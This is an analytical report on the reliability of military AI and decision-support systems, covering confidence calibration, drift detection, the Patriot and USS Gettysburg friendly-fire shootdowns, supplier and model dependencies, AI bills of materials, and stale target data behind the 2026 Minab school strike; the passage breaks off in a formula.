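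Stronger models can still badly misjudge their chances of solving hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average estimate was 62 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by estimating 50 percent for every problem. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75 percent or higher and 5 of the other 70.

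Part of that overconfidence may come from selection, because keeping only the highest estimates means keeping many that are too high. The same can happen in a headquarters where a commander sees only the three top-rated plans out of fifty.

Neither study used military questions, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across varied tasks. Models were overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest. A staff could run its own test by giving the model a few hundred questions from past exercises with known answers, asking for a probability with each answer, and computing the two measures. It would have to repeat the test for every new model, and under the Pentagon's January strategy new models could arrive within 30 days of public release. Until a model has been tested, "high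 confidence" in a drafted assessment is best used to decide the order in which to check its claims.

### Drift and unfamiliar inputs

Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a model's test results a poor guide to its current performance. The most direct way to measure drift is to compare recent outputs with the truth. This is hard in wartime because nobody visits most of the road junctions, and the cases someone confirms may be the easy ones.

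Engineers therefore also look for indirect signs of falling performance. They can compare recent images with the test images for brightness, viewing angle or resolution, and check whether the detector is flagging more objects than usual or its scores have shifted. Such changes do not prove that performance has fallen, since alerts may double either because the detector is misreading wet roads or because an enemy brigade has arrived.

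Users are sometimes the first to notice that a system's performance has slipped. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, recounts that XVIII Airborne Corps soldiers saw an algorithm perform less well as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. The circumstances were favourable because the soldiers knew the algorithm well and the developers worked with the corps in 90-day cycles of building and testing. A new user might not know what normal performance looks like, and continuous monitoring in service requires someone to keep records.

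Drift appears across many inputs, but a single strange image can also cause an error. An unfamiliar-input detector, or out-of-distribution detector, estimates how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold. A simple version raises the alarm when the main model's highest score is low. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images, or run several models and check whether their outputs differ.

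Each method misses some cases. The simple version gives no warning when the main model is wrong but highly confident, as the Air Force's was. A network may also discard the details that make an object new, so that its internal representation of an unfamiliar vehicle resembles that of a familiar one. Several models trained on the same data may make the same mistake. A good decoy also looks familiar, because the enemy built it to resemble the launchers in the training images.

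Alarms for unfamiliar images can also be mostly false when such images are rare. Suppose 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the alarm catches 95 percent of those but also goes off for 5 percent of ordinary images. Out of 10,000 images, it gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only 16 percent of the alarms are right, and tired operators may start to dismiss them. Engineers should test the alarm on the kinds of unfamiliar images the unit expects to encounter, such as those showing smoke, snow or captured vehicles, and tell operators how many it caught.

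Many changes are predictable and don't require an alarm. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system. For example, a unit moving from desert to snow can restrict use of the detector before leaving.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when operators know a system's successes better than its errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and hit at least eight. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

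Alongside those nine missiles, there were some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace, there could have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

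The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, on March 22. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had authority to fire in self-defence. *Explainable AI for Air War Operations* (Singh, 2023) lists causes from the Royal Air Force inquiry, including the software's criteria for classifying targets and the lack of a friend-or-foe signal from the aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe equipment performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

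Commanders then put launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, led the Army's study of the human factors behind the shootdowns. In the second shootdown, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker then locked on to a US Navy F-18.

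MIT Technology Review notes that crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for a false track could therefore look much like one for a real missile. The Army had also trained operators to trust the software. Hawley traces that trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army took Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles as proof that its automatic mode worked. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to confuse it. Hawley called Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

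An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His view is more persuasive about the decision to fire than about the seconds after launch, for which the board had its own evidence. Better knowledge of the software's errors might not have saved either aircraft, because the friend-or-foe equipment was poor and the batteries had weak links to other air defence units. But it would have given the crews a reason to question a lone missile track in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

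A mass missile attack can overwhelm crews who insist on checking every track, so Hawley wants them to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught operators to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. As of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

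### What an operator should be told

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system deserves trust and when it is most likely to fail. Operators need a shorter version, on the same screen as the recommendation. For the launcher detector, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

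| What the operator needs to know | Example for a snowy day |
|---|---|
| What did engineers test it on? | Current model version, 6,000 satellite images from 2026, 400 of them with snow, none with decoys |
| How often was it right in conditions like these? | In snow, it found 31 of 50 launchers, and 31 of its 258 alerts were launchers |
| What does a high score mean here? | Of 60 alerts in snow that scored 90 or more, 21 were launchers |
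| How does it fail? | It confuses launchers with fuel tankers and misses launchers under nets |

Counts are better than percentages because they show how small a test was. If the detector found 3 of 10 launchers in a test, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. Where engineers have no results for the present conditions, the entry should read "not tested" instead of giving the overall average. The statement covers only the software. Measuring how well people make decisions with it requires trials with crews, such as the Air Force's DASH experiments.

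Such a list would help an enemy who obtained it, which is a good reason to classify it but not to keep it from operators. Finding people to do the tests is a harder problem. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks. Units could fill some of the gaps themselves. CSET recommends certifying units regularly and sharing their performance figures with data scientists and testers. An exercise in the snow, where the staff know where every launcher is, would supply the figures for that row.

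## What does the system depend on, and who notices when a part fails?

A detector's test results hold only while its inputs arrive complete and on time. In combat, data links drop out, sensors fail and suppliers change their software, sometimes without the operators knowing. A 2024 friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea shows how dangerous that can be.

### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. Two systems helped the cruiser's crew tell the carrier's jets from Houthi missiles. Link 16 is a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an approaching aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A missile does not reply,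 but if the equipment is faulty, a friendly jet may also seem not to have replied.

Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy investigation, released in December 2025, on repeated losses of Link 16 and several intermittent IFF faults, including "stale IFF video". The ship's systems also sometimes failed to match IFF replies with the radar tracks that ships share. Sailors noticed these faults, but nobody properly reported them up the chain of command.

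On the evening of the incident, the Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen. According to Air Force Times, Link 16 then went down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shootdown. The Houthis fired drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the jets flew back, a helicopter landing on the cruiser forced the crew to reduce the ship's main radar coverage until shortly before the shootdown. The cruiser's IFF and the radar on the early warning aircraft overhead were also faulty.

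At about the same time, the watch changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Crew members also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When F/A-18s returning to the carrier appeared as unknown contacts, the crew took them for cruise missiles.

In the early hours of December 22, the crew fired at two of the jets. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

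The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Elsewhere in the strike group, a military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

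Investigators largely faulted poorly trained sailors who relied too much on technology, AP reports. They found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, and said sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had not helped plan the strikes. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

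It is less clear how much the equipment mattered. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only training, teamwork and a failure to challenge decisions. The Aviationist says no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes the IFF and radar faults. TWZ quotes the investigators' conclusion, which includes the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. The faults probably removed the easiest way to identify the jets, and because the crew didn't know this, they had less reason to try more difficult methods.

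A Navy official told reporters that engineers later found the IFF software problem "across the board", not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use.

People, not machine learning, misidentified the jets, using conventional equipment that was partly broken. AI software that combined the same feeds would also need information on which of them were working. Suppose nine in ten approaching contacts are friendly aircraft and the rest are hostile missiles. Working IFF gets a reply from 98 percent of the aircraft and none of the missiles, so a contact that doesn't reply has an 85 percent chance of being hostile. If IFF is completely down, no contact replies, and the chance falls back to 10 percent. Software that still treated IFF as working would show 85 percent in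 both cases.

### Mapping the dependencies

A dependency is anything outside a component that it needs in order to work properly. Engineers can draw a dependency map by starting from one output and tracing everything that contributes to it. For a recommendation to strike a missile launcher, the map might include these parts:

| Dependency | Example | How it can mislead without stopping |
|---|---|---|
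| Sensors | Satellite, drone camera, ground radar | The radar covers only part of its usual area |
| Links | Satellite relay, radio network | Some messages arrive late or not at all |
| Databases | Target records, maps, list of protected sites | An entry is out of date, or another database holds the correction |
| Models | Image detector, language model | A new version gives different scores to the same images |
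| Cloud services | Storage, computing, user login | The service supplies a saved copy when the original is unavailable |
| Suppliers | Software company, AI developer, satellite operator | The company updates a product without telling its users |

The map also needs to show every output that uses a failed part. An engineer may start with a strange recommendation and look for its cause, but a watch officer who hears that IFF is down needs to know immediately which symbols on the screen are now doubtful.

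Replacing several systems with one leaves fewer connections to map and fewer that could break, but it increases the damage a single failure can do. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Staff may now have no older tool to fall back on, or to compare with Maven when something looks wrong.

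A long chain of reliable parts can be much less reliable than any one of them. Suppose a recommendation needs six services, each of which is up 99 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the share of time when all six are up is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

In a 30-day month, each service would be down for about 7 hours, but the recommendation would be unavailable for about 42. For the whole chain to be up 99 percent of the time, each service would have to be up about 99.83 percent of the time.

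Services often fail together. Several may share a generator, a data centre or a faulty piece of software, and jamming can cut many radio links at once. If the outages of six necessary services overlap, the chain is up more than 94 percent of the time.

Engineers can overestimate how much a backup link protects them if it shares a dependency with the main link. Two independent links, each up 99 percent of the time, would both be down at the same time for only about 4 minutes a month. But if a shared generator causes half of each link's downtime, they will be down together for about 3.6 hours a month. Outages also tend to come when equipment is under the most strain, so a link that works 99 percent of the time over a year may be much less dependable during an attack.

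### When a part keeps running but sends bad data

The availability calculation counts a service as up if it responds, even if its data is old or incomplete. When a part stops completely, operators usually notice because a screen goes blank or an error message appears. A silent failure degrades the output without any sign the operator would notice. A link that loses every third message still produces a map full of moving symbols. If a drone feed covers only half of its assigned area, a road that looks empty on the map may be empty or may not have been observed.

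The Gettysburg lost Link 16 for three hours, which was a visible failure. The more dangerous period came later, when, according to investigators, there was an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

Engineers can detect some failures with a heartbeat, a short message that a component transmits at regular intervals. If several in a row are missing, the software raises an alarm. This detects a part that has stopped, but a computer can keep transmitting heartbeats on time while passing on hour-old data. A stronger check is to see whether the system correctly shows something the crew already knows about. If a ship's own helicopter is flying nearby and doesn't show up as friendly, the crew has found an identification fault before it affects a decision to fire.

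Age limits help with old data. A jet flying at 250 knots covers nearly 8 kilometres in a minute, so its reported position is useful for only seconds, while a bridge's position may be good for years. The software should count age from when the sensor took the measurement, since a delayed message can look new when it arrives. Once the limit has passed, the display should mark the information as old rather than delete it, because deleting an old "friendly" label could turn a jet into an unknown contact.

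A declared degraded mode is a set of rules, agreed in advance, for working without a particular part. For IFF, the rules might be that a missing reply no longer counts as evidence of an enemy, and that the crew must try to identify the contact another way before firing. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, so crews must be able to finish the extra check within that time, and they need to have practised it. Someone must also have the authority to declare the mode and the duty to tell everyone who uses the affected data.

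In a good handover briefing between watches, the outgoing officer names each open fault, the outputs it affects and any temporary rules, and the incoming officer repeats them back. If the fault list stays on the screen until someone closes each entry, the handover depends less on a tired officer's memory. Neither the briefing nor the list helps with a fault that the outgoing crew never noticed or recorded.

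Senior officers also need to see the faults together, because several tolerable faults on different ships may add up to an intolerable risk. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated within the strike group.

### The AI model and its supplier

The system also depends on the AI model and the company that supplies it. When the Iran war began, US Central Command was using Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. The day before the war began, Hegseth had set a six-month deadline to phase out Anthropic's products. The company had insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

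Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and wording that works well with one model may work badly with another.

Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon finished moving off Anthropic's models. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Some may have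 used it outside Maven, or parts of Maven may have switched later than Michael suggested.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on October 11 that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that customers can run on their own computers. Sankar also said that the ability to switch models drives Palantir's commercial growth, so he has a reason to make switching look easy. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and former defence official, took the long delay as evidence that these models are "not just plug and play". Judging the effect on operations would require error rates on the same tasks before and after the change, and no such figures appear to be public.

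Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, because that model could have fallen behind its competitors. By May, the department had authorised eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the department if it loses one, but also gives testers more models to assess. Because application developers choose the models, two analysts in the same headquarters may be using different ones without realising it.

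The models will also keep changing. The Department of War's January strategy calls for a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days of a model's release. The Pentagon must therefore be able to update quickly, but this rule does not clearly oblige every headquarters to do so. The strategy also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models, which gives suppliers a strong reason to provide it. War on the Rocks describes the rule as requiring adoption within 30 days, and argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computers and testing methods to keep up.

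The strategy also requires programmes to use modular designs with documented interfaces, which should make a failed or unwanted part easier to replace. But even replacing a model with a better one can temporarily make a team perform worse if nobody tells the operators about the change.

When an update changes the kinds of errors a model makes, more errors can reach the finished summaries even if the model has become more accurate. In a hypothetical example, an old model makes ten errors in every 100 summaries, eight in place names and two in times. An analyst has learned to check the place names, so only two errors get through. The new model makes six errors, one in a place name and five in times. If the analyst still checks only place names, five errors get through.

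Operators may not notice such a change. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. People can notice a change in speed or style within minutes, but it may take hundreds of checked outputs to detect that a rare error has become more or less frequent. The screen should name the model version, and the unit should hear about updates in advance. Engineers can run both versions on the same past cases, tell operators where the results differ, and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs badly. This is easier when the model runs on the military's own computers, because a supplier can't change it remotely without the military's involvement.

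### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should include. The AI entries supplement those in an ordinary SBOM, because an AI system also contains conventional software.

OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* describes a machine-readable list with seven groups of information:

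- details about the list itself
- the AI models
- the datasets
- the infrastructure
- the security controls
- the properties of the system
- performance measures

The list can also help users find out which external services an AI system relies on, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), but a military buyer could make such a list a contract requirement. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also updated the guidance for ordinary SBOMs. That guidance applies to AI software and to software that suppliers run as an online service, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

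These lists are most useful when a problem affects many systems. If the Pentagon had held up-to-date lists for every system in February, officials could have searched them for Claude on the day Hegseth ordered its removal. A similar search could find every ship or headquarters running a faulty software version, or every third-party application in NGC2 that uses a particular model.

A complete list of the system's components and training data may be hard to compile, because a supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret or lack complete records of it. An enemy who obtained the list could also look for components with known weaknesses. The military can ease the trade secret problem by letting cleared staff see details that the supplier doesn't publish, and it can reduce the risk from an enemy by classifying the list. But both measures make the list harder to share with the engineers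 who need it.

A list can also become outdated quickly. If a supplier updates an online model every few weeks, a bill of materials from the original purchase soon no longer matches the system in use. Software can produce a new list with each release, but only if the supplier reports the change. Guidance on these lists may also need frequent revision. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance is expected to change as AI develops.

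The most serious limitation is that a list of parts doesn't show how closely the system depends on each part or whether that part is working. An entry for Claude would not necessarily have shown how many of Maven's prompts and workflows needed rebuilding. A perfect list of the Gettysburg's software would have included its IFF programs, but the new watch couldn't have learned from it that IFF was faulty that night.

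## Where did the data come from, and how old is it?

A command system can recommend a strike on the wrong building even when every sensor, link and model is working, because the building was classified years ago and nobody has corrected the entry. Such an error appears to have led to the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 Iran war. On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

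The Pentagon investigated the destruction of an Iranian school but had not released its findings by early December. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, above all in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security, the two were separated between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances opened. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Images from December 2025 appear to show dozens of people playing in the yard, according to a Greek summary of CNN's reporting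 (Sofokleous10, *CNN*, 2026).

The base was a lawful target. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reported. Missiles nearby would explain the military's interest in the compound, but they would not make a working school a military target.

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reconstructs the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to collect their children. Explosions then hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. Just Security reports three, and the AP could not verify how many there were.

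The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. It is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, and a video that the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated shows one hitting the base next door. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then told Fox News in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

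Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and recorded at least 157 dead, including 123 children. The names make this the best-supported minimum. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 students. The AP gives 168 as Iranian state media's figure for all the dead. Aydogan (2026), writing for the Turkish agency Anadolu, gives 168 as state media's figure for the children alone, plus 14 teachers. Either state media changed its count or an outlet changed what the number referred to when copying it from another.

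### How the record stayed wrong

An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a tool that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. An official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the people developing targets never learned this. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) entry still classified the building as part of the base, and Just Security reports that Central Command officers derived their targeting coordinates from that entry without checking whether it was current.

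Early accounts were less clear about the label. In March, one person told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had identified the building as a factory. Later reports consistently describe an IRGC facility.

The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its intended successor, the more automated Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

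Old target data is a longstanding problem. Some of the data the US military used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images had already shown the painted walls and the pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The officials may have had poorer or older images, or they may have missed what was in them.

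CNN reported in July, citing three unnamed sources, that the target-development platform contained alerts that some Iranian records needed re-checking. Adding such a site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to Sofokleous10. Senior commanders approved some anyway, including the school, and two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The old intelligence came from both MIDB and MARS, according to Straight Arrow News, so moving a record into MARS, the newer system, does not make it current.

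Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the alerts probably appeared on many records at once, which would have made any single alert easy to override. An alert also gave a commander less information than the analyst's note, since it showed that the record was old but not that the building had changed.

Analysts tried to update the records before the war but ran out of time. Aydogan reports that they refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until later. This order makes sense because a missile launcher can move within an hour and a building can't. But a strike based on old launcher data will often hit empty ground, while one based on old building data hits whoever has moved in.

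Other checks were missing or weak. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one after Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the commands in this work, shrank from more than 30 staff to seven, according to a letter from House members published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work updating lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said Pentagon staff already knew the lists were out of date.

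US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it used vetting is not publicly known. A former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

### Maven's part in the error

Staff loaded the school site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, but before the Iran war Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

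Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

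Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. Maven may have done everything the contract required while its users relied on a check it never performed. An operator could avoid this mistake if the screen showed which checks the software had and had not run on each record, for example "compared with imagery from the past year: no".

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it would be more useful to know how many they missed. Central Command could test this by planting known errors in a set of old records and counting how many the functions miss. Some targeting experts also favour an automatic comparison with public services such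 as Google Maps, which might well have caught this error because the school had appeared online for years.

In early reports, the error was mostly attributed to people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human one. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September listed over-reliance on AI among several causes. Their account doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because relying too much on a tool is also a human error.

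Accounts of the language model Claude, which worked with Maven at the time, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the targets.

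The best-supported explanation is that people failed to update the building's entry, which left it misclassified, and that commanders then waived the re-check. Maven probably carried the old label forward quickly, in a form that looked well supported. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high through every stage of review. The evidence about how much anyone relied on Maven is weaker, because it consists of a few officials' descriptions of "some" personnel.

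### The unreleased inquiry

A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that it was delayed because failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps needed further investigation. Cohen's sources said the inquiry and the assessment could have run at the same time. They also said Central Command had locked away its interviews with the service members involved, and that those interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching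 strikes avoid similar mistakes.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target of the Iran school strike, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the Pentagon's report on the strike would not be released until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Atlantic wrote on November 22 that Congress still had no answers about the strike, according to the Hezbollah-run channel Al-Manar's *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations*. Draft defence bills in both chambers would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, but Congress had not agreed on a final text by early December.

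### Recording the history of one record

A good provenance record would have let an officer see how little evidence supported the Minab classification. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV. Its three basic parts are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a database entry. An activity, such as an analysis, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

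Suppose an intelligence database lists a warehouse at a river port as an ammunition store. In PROV, the history of this fictional record might look like this:

| Item | Type | What the provenance record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Image 4471 | Entity | A satellite pass generated it on March 3, 2019 |
| Image analysis | Activity | Sergeant Hale performed it on March 5, 2019, using image 4471 |
| Warehouse record, version 1 | Entity | The analysis generated it from image 4471 |
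| Periodic review | Activity | Lieutenant Marsh performed it on January 10, 2026, using version 1 |
| Warehouse record, version 2 | Entity | The review generated it from version 1 |
| Hale and Marsh | Agents | Both acted on behalf of the same intelligence centre |

PROV has standard names for the links between these items. The "used" link connects an activity to what went into it, "wasGeneratedBy" connects an entity to the activity that produced it, and "wasDerivedFrom" connects a newer entity to an older one. Software can follow the links backwards from any symbol on a map.

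The review has one "used" link, which shows that Marsh looked only at the existing record. Version 2 dates from 2026, but all its evidence comes from a single image taken in 2019. If Marsh had ordered a new image, the review would have a second "used" link, and the classification would be based on new evidence.

PROV can't make anyone fill in the record or show whether Hale read the image correctly. It also helps only if different tools use the same identifier for the same building. If an analyst logs a change under a street address while the target database uses a facility number, software may never connect the two, even if each tool's history is thorough.

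### Collection, review and display

An operator who looks up the warehouse on December 5, 2026 could see any of three dates.

| Date | What it means | Example | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | When a sensor or person observed the site | March 3, 2019 | 7 years, 9 months |
| Last review | When someone last checked the record | January 10, 2026 | Nearly 11 months |
| Display | When the software drew the symbol | December 5, 2026, 14:05 | None |

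Only the collection date shows how long the site has had to change without anyone noticing. An "updated today" label may refer to when the data was displayed, and a database may reset its "last modified" date when a clerk corrects a spelling. The review date is useful if the record also shows what the reviewer examined. According to The Decoder, several reviews of the Minab building left its classification unchanged, so a recent review date would have been falsely reassuring.

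When software combines several sources, it should show when the evidence for each claim was collected. For example, a drone may have confirmed this morning that a warehouse is standing, while the only evidence that it holds ammunition is from 2019. If the software puts this morning's date on the whole record, the ammunition claim will look current.

Even slow change produces many errors in a long list. If a share *c* of sites changes use each year, and nobody updates the records, the share still correct after *t* years is:

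(1 − *c*)ᵗ

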